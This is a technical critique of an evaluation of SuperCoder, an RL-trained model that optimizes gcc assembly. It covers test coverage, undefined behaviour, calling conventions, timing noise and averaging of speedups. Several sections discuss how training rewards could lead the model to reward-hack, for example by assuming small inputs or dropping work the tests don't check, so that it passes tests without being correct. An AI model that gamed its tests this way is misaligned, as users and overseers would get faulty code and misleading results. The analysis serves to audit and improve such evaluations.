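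Nine tests with numbers up to a million would never reveal this, but a single test with numbers drawn at random from the whole 64-bit range almost certainly would. The earlier arithmetic therefore depends heavily on where the inputs come from.

Whether the candidate is wrong depends on which inputs are allowed. If the contest problem limits inputs to numbers below a billion, the candidate works on every allowed input. But the prompt contains only the C source and gcc's assembly, not the problem statement, so the model would be guessing the limit. For many x86 processors, LLVM's C compiler gets most of the benefit safely by adding a run-time check. The program uses the short division if both numbers fit in 32 bits and the long one otherwise. If the test inputs are all small, no test would reach the long division.

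Skipping an edge case usually saves little time. For example, gcc puts a check before many loops to test whether the loop should run at all. A candidate without that check might go wrong on an empty list, but it would save only an instruction or two, so the reward would not strongly favor it. A model is more likely to omit the check by mistake than because of the reward.

### Which shortcuts SuperCoder is likely to have learned

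The assembly programs are unlikely to contain stored test answers, since the prompts left out the tests and each training program appeared only once. At most, the model might remember the sample inputs that contest websites publish with their problems, if Alibaba's training data for Qwen included them.

A single pass through the data offers much less protection against assumptions about the range of inputs, because they carry over from one program to another. If contest inputs are usually small, replacing 64-bit divisions with 32-bit ones will pass the tests for hundreds of different programs, and the reward will reinforce the habit every time, even if the model never sees a test.

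A model that had learned in training to assume small inputs for a problem could also pass the tests on a different solution to that problem in the evaluation, because the two solutions would normally have the same test inputs. Training and evaluation probably share problems, since CodeNet contains only about 4,000. If the group split its programs at random, at least four fifths of the evaluation programs would be expected to share a problem with some training program, however unevenly the programs are spread over the problems. The same may apply to the 200 randomly drawn programs.

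The training could have encouraged such shortcuts, but neither the paper nor the dissertation reports an audit of SuperCoder's output for them. The group's two detailed published case studies show code written by Claude Opus 4, not SuperCoder. An earlier assembly optimizer exploited gaps in its tests, so it is plausible that SuperCoder does too, though no example has been published.

SuperCoder tends to edit gcc's output, which makes a candidate that passes the tests more likely to be correct. If a candidate keeps 120 of gcc's 130 lines, it can go wrong only where the other ten affect the result, and gcc's developers have tested the compiler that produced the rest far more thoroughly than any nine inputs could. Wei and colleagues don't report how much of gcc's assembly SuperCoder usually keeps.

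### When the model sees its failures

In one experiment, which Wei calls iterative refinement, the tests were no longer fully hidden. After each attempt, the next prompt included the previous program, along with the error messages if it failed to assemble or the test failures if it failed a test. If the program passed, the prompt presented it as a successful attempt to improve on. SuperCoder, the untrained Qwen model and Claude Opus 4 all improved over several rounds, and SuperCoder improved most.

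Programmers work this way too, and it is a reasonable way to use such a model, but it changes what a pass means. Wei doesn't specify what the prompt includes about a failed test. If it includes the input and the expected output, the model can patch its program for that one input without fixing the underlying mistake. Passing the test would then be weak evidence that the program works on inputs the model hasn't seen.

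Repeated attempts weaken the evidence even if the model learns nothing from the messages. If it writes four different candidates, each wrong on 10% of inputs, each has a 39% chance of passing nine random tests, and the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. Best-of-8 sampling, which keeps the fastest passing candidate out of eight, has the same weakness. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of tests and use it only once, on the final program.

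The headline figures of 95.0% and 1.46 come from single attempts without feedback, so none of this affects them.

### Reading the pass rates

A pass rate of 95.0% means that 190 of 200 candidates passed. If we treat the 200 programs as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 91% to 97%. Wei's ±0.0 covers only repeated runs on the same 200 programs, so it leaves out the variation that would come from choosing different programs. The supervised fine-tuning model's 92.5% is five programs lower, which is too small a difference to tell much about how the two methods would compare on other programs.

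Since a copy of gcc's output would pass every test, a pass rate means little without the speedup. It also depends on giving the model gcc's output to start from. SuperCoder produced nothing that assembled when given only the C code, which isn't surprising because every training prompt had included gcc's assembly. But other models' pass rates also fell when Wei and colleagues left that assembly out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best without it, but still dropped from 58.5% to 16.0%. Meta's llm-compiler-13b fell from 59.5% to 0.5%, despite its earlier training on assembly code. Much of these models' correctness seems to come from the compiler's version of the program.

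The assembler rejects some candidates before any test runs. Separating those from the candidates that fail a test shows how much work the tests do:

| Model and setting | Assembled and linked | Passed every test | Share of assembled candidates that failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder, first version of the paper | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0% |
| SuperCoder, five runs | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1% |
| SuperCoder, random programs | 98.5% | 93.5% | 5% |
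| SuperCoder, four worked examples in the prompt | 93.0% | 81.0% | 13% |
| llm-compiler-13b | 60.5% | 59.5% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, before training | 77.9% | 61.4% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.0% | 51.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 5.0% | 94% |

The tests can reject bad code, as they did with nearly all of GPT-4o's. In the first version of the paper, though, every SuperCoder candidate that assembled also passed, so the tests added no information beyond whether the code assembled. The model may have learned to write equivalent programs, or to write programs that pass tests like these. Either would explain the result, and a mixture of the two is plausible.

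We can't tell from the failures the tests caught how many they missed. On the random programs, 197 candidates assembled and 10 of those failed. If every faulty candidate was wrong on 10% of inputs, nine random tests would catch about 61% of them, so 10 caught would suggest about 6 missed. If the error rate was only 1%, the same number of tests would catch fewer than 9% of them, and 10 caught would suggest more than 100 missed. It's also possible that all 10 crashed on every input and the other 187 are correct.

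New inputs would help settle this. CodeContests+ covers most of the problems in CodeContests, the source of SuperCoder's test inputs, and has generators that can produce as many inputs as needed. For the problems it covers, someone could run SuperCoder's passing candidates and gcc's versions on a few hundred new inputs each and compare the outputs. This would catch most faults that affect at least 1% of inputs, though it wouldn't prove equivalence. It would also be far less work than the original training run.

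SuperCoder's pass rate is also sensitive to the prompt. It fell to 90.5% with two worked examples added and to 81.0% with four, while the average speedup rose to 1.59 and 1.54 respectively. The examples seem to have led the model to try riskier optimizations. Claude Opus 4's pass rate fell much further, from 51.5% to 15.0% with two examples, although more of its code assembled.

The comparison with other models needs similar care because none of them had practiced this task, while SuperCoder had seen thousands of examples in the same format. Llm-compiler-13b dates from 2024, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer models could do. Some of the failures had little to do with understanding assembly. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored zero because it spent its whole response discussing possible optimizations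 and never wrote the program. GPT-4o's failures more often came from breaking the low-level conventions that assembly code has to follow. An automated search for a better prompt raised its pass rate only from 5.0% to 7.5%, so the wording of the request wasn't the main obstacle.

GPT-5 had the oddest result, passing the tests on just 12 of the 200 programs but averaging a speedup of 1.13. Since every failure counts as a speedup of 1, those 12 programs must have run about 3.2 times as fast as gcc's on average. GPT-5 may have found much better algorithms for a few programs, or some of the 12 may have left out work that the tests didn't check. The published figures would be the same either way.

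## Undefined behaviour and calling conventions

Some faults would go undetected however many inputs were tested, because each test compares only the text that a program prints. A program also changes registers, memory and the processor's flags, which are single bits that record facts such as whether the last result was zero. The operating system discards these changes when the program exits. A candidate can print the right answer and still leave registers or memory in a state that would break other code. For some programs, the C standard doesn't specify what the right answer is.

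### What the C source permits

Undefined behavior is the C standard's term for program actions on which it places no requirements. Adding 1 to the largest number that an int can hold is one of them. A compiler may assume that a program never does this, and the assumption often lets it produce faster code. Take this function:

```c
int grows(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

If the addition never overflows, x + 1 is always greater than x. gcc -O3 therefore leaves out both the addition and the comparison, and the function returns 1 every time:

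```
grows:
    movl $1, %eax
    ret
```

A candidate might instead do what the C code literally describes:

```
grows:
    leal 1(%rdi), %eax
    cmpl %edi, %eax
    setg %al
    movzbl %al, %eax
    ret
```

The two versions return the same result for every int except the largest, 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that number on an x86 processor wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the candidate returns 0 where gcc's version returns 1. Both are correct translations of the C function, since the standard permits any result for that input. This candidate is slower than the baseline, so training would discourage it. But a faster candidate can differ from the baseline in the same way, because the model is given the C source and can produce code that relies on signed overflow never happening, even where gcc's code doesn't.

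Reading a local variable before the program has stored anything in it is usually undefined behaviour. The compiled program generally uses whatever an earlier calculation left in the register or memory location.

### Refinement and equality

There are two reasonable standards for judging a candidate when the source contains undefined behavior. Write B(x) for the set of behaviors that the C standard permits the source program on input x. The candidate P′ refines the source if

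> P′(x) is in B(x), for every x in X.

The candidate may do only what the source allows. The task definition at the start is stricter and requires the candidate to match the baseline, with P′(x) = P(x) for every x in X.

For an ordinary input, B(x) usually contains a single output, and refinement and equality agree. For an input that leads to undefined behaviour, B(x) contains every possible behaviour, including a crash. Refinement then accepts any candidate, but equality requires it to do whatever gcc's version does. If gcc compiled the program correctly, the baseline refines the source, and so does any candidate equal to the baseline. A candidate can also refine the source without being equal to the baseline, as the literal version of `grows` does.

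Wei and colleagues assume that gcc's assembly behaves identically to the C program. This is fair only if the program never does anything undefined, because otherwise it has no single behaviour for the assembly to match.

Compiler writers aim for refinement, which gives an optimizer more freedom than equality does. But many programs work only by accident, which is a reason to require equality. If a company has used gcc's version of such a program for years, a candidate that only refines the source could produce different results even though the C code hasn't changed. SuperCoder's prompt doesn't specify whether the C source or the assembly takes precedence.

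Undefined behaviour doesn't justify every assumption about inputs. For example, the earlier candidate that replaced a 64-bit division with a 32-bit one fails under both standards, because C defines the remainder of two unsigned numbers whenever the divisor isn't zero.

### Accidents in the expected outputs

The tests compare the candidate's outputs with those Wei and colleagues recorded by running the original submission, so they apply neither standard exactly. If that run involved undefined behaviour, the recorded output is one of many that C permits, but the candidate must match it to pass.

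Suppose a contest program adds up a list of numbers but never sets the total to zero first. In the recorded run, the total happened to start at zero, so the program printed the correct sum. A candidate keeps the total in a different register, which happens to contain 7, and prints a sum that is 7 too high. It fails the test, although C permits both outputs equally. Now suppose the total started at 32,767 in the recorded run. A candidate would pass only if its sum was also 32,767 too high, so one that started from zero would fail. If the starting value was part of a memory address, it might be impossible to pass reliably, because Linux normally randomizes memory addresses each time a program runs.

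The optimization level of the recorded run matters too, and Wei and colleagues don't specify it. Without optimization, gcc keeps local variables in memory, while at -O3 it keeps most of them in registers, so an uninitialized total could start from a different value at each level. If they recorded the outputs at one level and took the baseline from another, a few baselines could fail their own tests, and an exact copy of one of those baselines would receive a reward of zero.

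Nobody has published a count of how many of the 8,072 programs have undefined behaviour on their test inputs. A rough count would be fairly easy to get, because gcc can insert run-time checks that report signed overflow, and other tools report uses of uninitialized values. The count would miss programs that overflow only on inputs outside the tests.

### Instructions that depend on the processor

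Assembly leaves much less undefined than C does. For example, an overflowing addition always wraps around on x86. But the results of a few instructions, such as bsr, depend on which processor runs them. Wei and colleagues give the 64-bit form of bsr as an example of the specialized instructions that Claude Opus 4 used in place of longer sequences.

The bsr ("bit scan reverse") instruction finds the position of the highest 1 in a number's binary form, counting from 0 at the right. For 5, which is 101 in binary, the result is 2. If the input is zero, which has no 1s, Intel's *BSR—Bit Scan Reverse*, in an older edition of the manual, describes the contents of the destination register as undefined. AMD's manual specifies that the register keeps its old value.

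The difference matters for a function like this one, which counts how many binary digits a number needs:

```c
int bits(unsigned x) {
    int n = 0;
    while (x > 0) { n++; x >>= 1; }
    return n;
}
```

Here is a fast candidate for it:

```
bits:
    movl $-1, %eax
    bsrl %edi, %eax
    incl %eax
    ret
```

For x = 5, bsr puts 2 in eax and the next instruction adds 1, giving 3. For x = 0, the candidate returns the correct answer, 0, only if bsr leaves the −1 already in eax unchanged. AMD guaranteed this, but Intel's older manual did not.

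Intel has since changed the manual. The October 2024 edition describes the destination as unmodified, as comex (2025), in *[llvm] [X86] Allow speculative BSR/BSF instructions on targets with CMOV (PR #102885)* pointed out to LLVM's developers. A few days later, Pilgrim (2025), in *[llvm] [X86] Handle BSF/BSF "zero-input pass through" behaviour (PR #123623)* proposed that LLVM rely on this behavior on 64-bit x86 processors. So whether Intel guarantees that the same candidate is correct on the same processor depends on the edition of the manual.

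Programmers considered this shortcut before Intel documented it. The Free Pascal compiler's version of the operation has to return 255 for an input of zero, which took three instructions. The Free Pascal proposal *2-instruction 0-jump 0-cmov BSR/F on x86 based on half-documented reality* would save one of them by relying on what processors actually do. Training a model only on the results of running code would favour the same shortcut.

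A 32-bit instruction normally clears the upper half of a 64-bit register, but behaviour still varies when bsr gets a zero. Pilgrim warns that some Intel processors fail to clear the upper half, while Intel notes in a footnote to its new wording that some older ones may clear it. QEMU, a program that imitates a processor, always cleared it. Scherer (2026), in *[PATCH v2] target/i386*, proposed a correction after finding that several real Intel and AMD machines left the whole register unchanged. A candidate that then uses the full register, perhaps as an array index, could therefore work on one machine and read the wrong memory on another.

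Beulich, in *[PATCH v2] x86emul*, notes that Intel and AMD processors have always set most of the arithmetic flags differently after bsr. Code can safely rely only on the zero flag, which shows whether the input was zero.

Compilers can also use bsr incorrectly. A GCC bug report describes optimized code that ran bsr on zero and gave a wrong result, even though the C source checked for zero before the calculation. GCC's developers committed a change in response.

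The instruction lzcnt, which counts the zeros in front of the highest 1, can give wrong results on older processors without any error. Its binary code is the code for bsr with an extra byte in front, and processors that don't support lzcnt ignore that byte and run bsr instead. For the 32-bit number 1, lzcnt gives 31 and bsr gives 0. The two results add up to 31 for every nonzero 32-bit number, so they are never equal. Intel's mainstream processors lacked lzcnt until 2013. The popcnt instruction in the earlier example is safer because a processor without it stops the program with an error.

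If the test machine supports lzcnt, adding more test inputs won't reveal the problem with it. This is only a possible fault, because Wei and colleagues don't report lzcnt in any model's output. Claude Opus 4 did use bsr and popcnt, but they don't report whether any of its programs used bsr on a zero.

### The rules that functions share

Functions in the same process use the same registers and the same stack, an area of memory that holds return addresses and temporary values. A calling convention lets separately written functions do this without damaging each other's data. Linux programs on 64-bit x86 processors follow the System V convention, which *AMD64 ABI Draft 0.99* (2007) sets out. These are the rules that matter most here:

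| Subject | Rule | What can happen if a program breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved registers | On return, rbx, rbp and r12 to r15 must hold the values they held on entry | The caller loses a value that it needed |
| Stack alignment | Immediately before a call, the stack pointer rsp must be a multiple of 16 | Some instructions that move 16 bytes at once crash |
| The al register | Before a call to a function such as printf, al must hold a number from 0 to 8 that is at least the number of vector registers containing arguments | printf may print the wrong floating-point number |
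| Red zone | A function may keep temporary data in the 128 bytes below rsp, but calls that it makes may overwrite them | The function reads back a wrong value |
| Direction flag | The flag must be clear on entry and return | Later copying of memory may run backwards |

A caller can keep a value in a preserved register during a call without storing it anywhere else. Harvard CS 61's *Calling convention* compares these registers to local variables. A function that uses one has to save the old value first and restore it before returning, normally with a push and a pop. Any function may overwrite the other general-purpose registers, apart from the stack pointer, so a caller that needs their contents has to save them itself.

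The al register, the lowest byte of rax, matters when calling variadic functions, which accept a varying number of arguments. One example is printf, which can print one number or ten. It receives floating-point arguments in the processor's vector registers and checks al to determine whether it needs to save any of those registers. When a program prints only whole numbers, gcc sets al to zero just before the call.

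The 128-byte red zone lets a small function store a few values without moving the stack pointer. This is safe if the function calls no other function, because signal handlers, which can interrupt a program at almost any moment, must not overwrite the red zone. Course notes from IIT Kanpur give an example of a function that can't use it because it calls a second function that could overwrite the data. Windows has no red zone, as ACCU's *Stack Frame Layout On x86-64* explains, and passes only four arguments in registers, so assembly that follows every Linux rule can still be wrong there.

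*AMD64 ABI Draft 0.99* applies the calling convention only to functions that other files can call. Functions called only within their own file may use any other convention that works, and compilers sometimes give them one. An audit that flagged every unsaved rbx would therefore report too many errors.

### A function that is right for every input and still wrong

The function times_nine returns nine times its argument. Here is a candidate for it that breaks one rule:

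```
times_nine:
    movl %edi, %ebx
    leal (%rbx,%rbx,8), %eax
    ret
```

The first instruction copies x into ebx, the lower half of rbx, and so overwrites the caller's value. The function still returns the right number for every x, so comparing its results with gcc's on all 4.3 billion possible arguments would show no difference.

In a program that reads one number, calls times_nine and prints the result, this does no harm. Now suppose that another programmer calls the function three times and adds up the results:

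```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 1; i <= 3; i++)
    total += times_nine(i);
```

The total should be 9 + 18 + 27 = 54. A compiler may keep total in ebx and i in ebp, since the convention protects both:

```
    xorl %ebx, %ebx
    movl $1, %ebp
.L2:
    movl %ebp, %edi
    call times_nine
    addl %eax, %ebx
    incl %ebp
    cmpl $4, %ebp
    jne .L2
```

On each pass, times_nine replaces the total with i, and the caller then adds 9 × i to it. The total is therefore 10, 20 and 30 after the three passes. The program finishes normally with 30 instead of 54, and the mistake is in times_nine. If the compiler had swapped the registers holding the total and i, the result would have been correct, because times_nine would only have overwritten i with itself.

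A misaligned stack is just as easy to miss. The startup code aligns the stack to 16 bytes before calling main, but the call pushes an 8-byte return address, so main starts 8 bytes off the boundary. gcc usually corrects this by subtracting another 8 from rsp before it calls printf, and adds the 8 back at the end. A candidate that drops both instructions does slightly less work, but it crashes if the C library was compiled so that printf stores data on the stack with movaps, which requires a 16-byte-aligned address. Otherwise it prints normally.

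With a misaligned stack, some calls to a library can work while others crash. When gcc compiles a variadic function, it usually adds code that saves the vector registers with movaps, but only if al isn't zero. A candidate with a misaligned stack might therefore print integers correctly but crash when it first prints a floating-point number. Updating the C library could also break the unchanged program.

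### Why complete programs hide these faults

SuperCoder's candidates are complete programs, and almost nothing runs after main returns. On a typical Linux system, the startup code takes main's return value and ends the process, so it doesn't matter if main has overwritten rbx. At -O3, gcc also copies many small functions into main, which leaves fewer calls between functions where breaking the calling convention could matter.

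The operating system can still read a program's exit status, a small number that indicates whether the program succeeded, after the program ends. A candidate that left out the instruction setting it to zero would print the right text but report failure. Wei and colleagues define correctness by the program's output and don't say whether their tests compare the exit status. But the timing tool they use normally stops when a program reports failure, so this fault would probably be noticed.

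Tests of contest programs can sometimes expose violations of the calling convention. For example, a program that sorts a list with the library function qsort must supply a comparison function, which qsort calls many times. If that function overwrites rbx without restoring it, and qsort is keeping an address there, the program will probably crash or sort wrongly in any test with more than a few items. The same program passes if that build of the library keeps nothing important in rbx.

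A recursive function that calculates Fibonacci numbers may keep one result in rbx while it works out the next. Removing the push and pop that protect rbx would save noticeable time, because the function runs millions of times, but would also corrupt the result immediately. In a function that runs only once, removing them could go undetected but would save only about a nanosecond. The speed reward for removing them is therefore weakest where the tests are most likely to miss the fault. A small function called from a long loop in main could be an exception, if main keeps nothing in rbx.

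How much these faults matter depends on what people do with the code. A candidate that only ever runs as a complete program, on the same machine and with the same library, may never cause trouble. Moving one of its functions into a library for other programs to call is much riskier, and the pass rate doesn't measure that risk.

### What the tests do catch

The tests do catch gross violations. Nearly all of GPT-4o's programs failed them, and Wei and colleagues list wrongly prepared function arguments, stack errors and missing directives among the causes.

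These faults tend to show immediately. printf reads the address of its format text from rdi and the first number to print from rsi. If a program swaps them, printf uses the number as an address and usually crashes. If a function pushes a register onto the stack and doesn't pop it before returning, the return instruction jumps to the saved value instead of the return address. If the program omits the directive (a command to the assembler) that makes main visible to the linker, the build fails before any test runs.

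These faults all damage the program that contains them, whereas the faulty times_nine damages only a caller that has a value in rbx. GPT-4o's results show that the tests catch damage to the program itself, but they can't show how often damage to a caller occurs in programs that pass.

In one published listing, Claude Opus 4 replaced a call to a checked version of printf with a call to the ordinary one, which removed a safety check. The checked version takes an extra first argument, so removing it moves every other argument to a different register. Claude Opus 4 correctly put the format text's address in rdi instead of rsi and the number in esi instead of edx, and still set al to zero. This is only one program by another model, but it shows that a language model can change a call without breaking the calling convention.

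SuperCoder's output may well contain few hidden violations. The gcc assembly in its prompt already saves the right registers, aligns the stack and sets al, so in most places the model only has to copy those lines, and deleting them rarely saves enough time to change the reward. However, training penalized only the violations that made a program fail. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that assembly written by a language model may "exhibit undefined behavior", but they report no audit of SuperCoder's use of registers or the stack.

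A short wrapper could do part of such an audit by loading known values into the six preserved registers, calling the candidate's main, and checking whether the values were still there afterwards. It would miss a function that overwrites rbx if main saves and restores that register. Finding such functions would require running the wrapper on each function separately and deciding which functions other files should be able to call. Checking the stack would require a debugger or an emulator that inspects rsp at every call into the C library.

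## How the speedup is timed and averaged

A candidate's speedup is a ratio of two measured running times, and the published 1.46 is an average of 200 such ratios. How informative this average is depends on how the programs are timed, the rule that counts every failure as 1, and the kind of average used.

### Timing one program

Wei and colleagues timed programs on a real processor with hyperfine, a command-line tool that runs a program repeatedly and reports statistics. They discarded the first three runs and averaged the next ten. The discarded runs let the operating system load the program and its libraries into memory, so disk reads don't slow the timed runs. Averaging reduces random variation. If single runs vary independently by about 10%, the mean of ten varies by about 3%, and the ratio of two such means by about 4.5%.

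The paper calculates speedup from the total time a program takes to run all its tests, so one test that lasts 50 milliseconds counts for more than eight that last 1 millisecond each. It reports the speedups but no absolute running times, so readers can't tell whether a typical program ran for 1 millisecond or 100.

The difference matters because every run includes the time that Linux needs to start the program, load the C library and clean up afterwards. For a small C program this often takes around a millisecond, and rewriting the program's own instructions does little to reduce it. Write c for this start-up time, w for the time the baseline spends in its own code, and k for the factor by which the candidate speeds up that code. Then

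> measured speedup = (c + w) / (c + w/k).

With c at 1 millisecond, the formula gives these results:

| Time in the baseline's own code | Speedup if the candidate's code is twice as fast | Speedup if the candidate's code takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 1 ms | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 ms | 1.83 | 11.00 |

Start-up time therefore pulls speedups towards 1 and hides some of the improvement in the code. SuperCoder's median speedup is 1.35, which corresponds to a 26% cut in running time. If the timing was fair, at least half of the evaluation programs must have spent a quarter or more of their time in code that a rewrite could remove.

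Very short programs are also hard to time accurately. By default, hyperfine runs each program through a shell and corrects for this by subtracting the time it measured for the shell to run an empty command. This correction adds a lot of noise for programs that take less than 5 milliseconds, and the documentation suggests the -N option, which runs them without a shell. Wei and colleagues don't say whether they used it.

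An error in the timing correction that is the same for both programs can exaggerate or shrink a real difference in speed, but it can't create one. Suppose the baseline really takes 1.0 millisecond and the candidate 0.8, a speedup of 1.25. Subtracting 0.3 milliseconds too much from both gives a measured speedup of 0.7/0.5 = 1.40, and subtracting 0.3 too little gives 1.3/1.1 = 1.18. If the errors differ, even identical programs can appear to run at different speeds. For example, if both take 1.0 millisecond, but the baseline's correction is 0.1 too small and the candidate's is 0.1 too large, the measured speedup is 1.1/0.9 = 1.22.

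### Run order, machine load and code layout

Processors change their clock speed as they heat up and as other programs draw power. If all the baselines are timed in the morning and all the candidates in the afternoon, any change in the machine between the two sessions shifts every ratio in the same direction. Alternating between baseline and candidate spreads such changes over both. Wei and colleagues don't specify the order, or whether they timed each baseline again alongside its candidate.

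Other programs running on the machine have a similar effect. The tests probably ran on the machine that was training the model, so they may have competed for processor time and memory with the software generating and scoring candidates.

Code layout can cause a more persistent error. Moving a loop by a few bytes can change its speed, even with the same instructions, because it changes where the loop falls relative to the processor's cache-line boundaries. Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues showed in 2009 that the order in which a program's files were linked, or the size of the user's environment variables, could change whether gcc's -O3 appeared to be faster than its -O2.

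A candidate nearly always has a different length from gcc's version, so its loops start at different addresses, which can change its speed. Timing it ten more times doesn't average out this effect, because the layout hardly changes between runs. Over 200 programs, the gains and losses from layout should mostly cancel out, but less so when someone picks the fastest of several candidates, since that favors layouts that happen to be fast. Such a layout does make the program faster on that machine, but the gain may disappear when the same code is linked into a different program.

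Wei and colleagues acknowledge that hardware fluctuations can affect their estimates despite the repeated runs. Chambon and colleagues cite the researchers behind PIE, a collection of slower and faster versions of C++ programs, who reported apparent speedups of 1.91 between identical programs, though this was presumably among their noisiest measurements and not the average. Earlier researchers used a simulated processor because it would give the same timing every time, but Wei and colleagues preferred real hardware because a simulator may not match it.

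### How the fallback rule turns noise into speedup

Random timing errors make some candidates look too fast and others too slow. These errors would roughly cancel in an ordinary average. The fallback rule prevents them from cancelling because it raises every ratio below 1 to 1 and leaves ratios above 1 unchanged.

To see how much difference it makes, suppose that every candidate is an exact copy of gcc's output. The true speedup is 1, but the measured ratio R varies. A common model for this kind of error is log-normal noise, in which the logarithm of R follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. For small values, σ is roughly the typical error as a fraction, so σ = 0.1 means errors of about 10% in the ratio. Half of the copies get a ratio below 1 and score 1. The other half score R. The expected score is

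> 1/2 + exp(σ²/2) × Φ(σ),

where Φ(σ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than σ. At σ = 0.1 the score is 1.04, and at σ = 0.3 it is 1.15. These figures illustrate the rule and are not estimates of the noise in SuperCoder's evaluation. But they do show that a model that only copies its input can appear to beat the compiler by several percent.

The rule scores each candidate as if a user kept gcc's version whenever the candidate was slower. But that user would have to decide from noisy timings. If the two programs were identical, noise would make the candidate look faster about half the time. The user would gain nothing from choosing it, but the score would record a gain.

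The training reward avoids this problem because it doesn't raise slow candidates to 1. A copy would earn exp(σ²/2) on average, which is only 1.005 at σ = 0.1. Timing noise made the reward harder to learn from but gave the model almost no extra reward for submitting a copy.

Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result. Setting the formula equal to 1.46 gives σ of about 0.7. At that level, nearly a third of comparisons between identical programs would be off by a factor of two or more, which is hard to believe after ten timed runs of each. The median is stronger evidence against this explanation. If all 200 candidates were copies, about half would score exactly 1 and the median would stay at about 1, however large the noise. SuperCoder's median of 1.35 therefore needs another explanation.

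A systematic timing bias could make copies of gcc's output appear faster than the original. If the baselines' times all came out 35% too long, perhaps because the machine was busier when they ran, the copies would have a median speedup of 1.35. One could check for this bias by timing gcc's output against a second copy of itself, using the same procedure, and seeing how far the result is from 1. Wei and colleagues don't report this check.

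Their results for other models come fairly close to such a check. In the first version of the paper, the untrained Qwen model passed the tests on 61.0% of the programs and Meta's llm-compiler-7b on 54.0%, and both had a median and 75th percentile speedup of 1.00. If the timing had favored every candidate by 35%, most of these passing programs should have scored well above 1, and so should both medians. The two models' programs could really have been slower than gcc's by about the amount of the bias, but that would be quite a coincidence. A large bias in favor of all candidates therefore looks unlikely, as long as the group timed SuperCoder under the same conditions as the other models.

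### What the interval of ±0.12 shows

SuperCoder's average speedup of 1.46 has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.12 over five runs. If the interval was calculated in the usual way, the five averages had a standard deviation of about 0.1. That is surprisingly large for an average over 200 programs, because independent errors of 10% in each program's speedup would change the average by only about 0.01 from one run to the next.

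Something else must have varied. The model may have written different candidates each time, though its pass rate was the same in all five runs, which makes large changes in its output less likely. A few programs may have had very large, unstable speedups. A single program whose speedup went from 1 to 21 would raise the average by 0.1. Or conditions on the machine may have changed between runs and shifted all the ratios by about 7%. Publishing the results for each program would show which of these happened.

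The lower end of the interval is 1.34, so the claim that SuperCoder's candidates were faster than gcc's code on this benchmark holds despite this variation. But the variation makes differences of a few hundredths between models nearly meaningless.

The interval also applies only to the 200 programs in the evaluation. In the first version of the paper, the middle half of SuperCoder's scores lay between 1.21 and 1.66. Given that spread, choosing a different 200 programs would typically change the average by another 0.02 or 0.03, or more if a few programs have very large speedups.

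In the later figures, the 25th percentile is 1.17, the median is 1.35 and the average is 1.46. A quarter of the programs gained 17% or less, including the 5% that failed and scored 1. The average is above the median because some programs gained much more than most.

### Speed among the programs that pass

The published average mixes two things, how often candidates pass and how fast the passing ones are. Write A for the published average, p for the pass rate and s for the average score among passing candidates. Failures score 1, so

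> A = p × s + (1 − p) × 1, and therefore s = (A − (1 − p)) / p.

For SuperCoder this gives (1.46 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1.48. For Claude Opus 4 it gives (1.43 − 0.485)/0.515 = 1.83. The same calculation works for the other models, including DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model:

| Model | Pass rate | Published average | Average among passing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 | 1.48 |
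| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| llm-compiler-13b | 59.5% | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.5% | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.0% | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, before training | 61.4% | 1.10 | 1.16 |

Among these models, SuperCoder has the highest published average speedup, but three others match or beat it when only candidates that pass the tests are counted. SuperCoder leads because its candidates pass more often. Since a fast program is useless if it prints wrong answers, users may well care more about the pass rate than about the speed of passing candidates.

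The last column doesn't compare the models fairly either, because each model passed on a different set of programs. Claude Opus 4 may have passed mostly on programs with a lot of room for speedup, or mostly on easy ones where SuperCoder also did well. A fair comparison would use only the programs that both models got right. The column also still counts passing candidates that ran slower than gcc's code as 1, so it somewhat overstates the true average ratio.

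With two worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's published average speedup fell from 1.43 to 1.13. Nearly all of the drop came from its lower pass rate of 15.0%, since its passing candidates still averaged about 1.87.

### Three ways to average

An arithmetic mean of speedups treats a program that runs for 2 milliseconds as just as important as one that runs for 100. Here are three invented programs:

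| Program | Baseline | Candidate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 ms | 0.5 ms | 4.00 |
| B | 10 ms | 10 ms | 1.00 |
| C | 100 ms | 80 ms | 1.25 |

The arithmetic mean of the speedups is (4 + 1 + 1.25)/3 = 2.08. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 1.71. The total running time falls from 112 to 90.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.24. Program A's speedup of 4 accounts for most of the gain in the arithmetic mean, but the program contributes only 1.5 of the 21.5 milliseconds saved.

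Many researchers prefer the geometric mean for ratios because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. If one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the geometric mean is 1, while the arithmetic mean is 1.25. The fallback rule would raise the slower program's score to 1, making the arithmetic mean 1.5. For someone who pays for computing time, the total running time is usually more useful than either mean, if the benchmark programs resemble the ones that person runs.

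Wei and colleagues report the arithmetic mean. SuperCoder's geometric mean is probably a little lower, perhaps around 1.4, because the median is 1.35 and a few large speedups raise a geometric mean less than an arithmetic one. The total time saved could be much smaller or larger than either mean suggests, and calculating it requires the absolute running times. Even for a single program, a speedup of 1.46 cuts the running time by 32%, not 46%.

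### The best of eight

SuperCoder's average speedup rises from 1.46 to 1.93 with eight candidates per program, and better pass rates can explain little of that increase. If the 5% of programs that failed had all passed with the usual speedup, the average would have risen only to about 1.48.

Lucky timings could explain more of the measured speedup. Suppose eight exact copies of gcc's output are each timed against the baseline, with independent log-normal noise of σ = 0.1, and the best ratio is kept. The largest of eight standard normal variables averages about 1.42, so the best ratio is typically near exp(0.142). The expected score is about 1.155, an apparent speedup of 15.5% for identical code.

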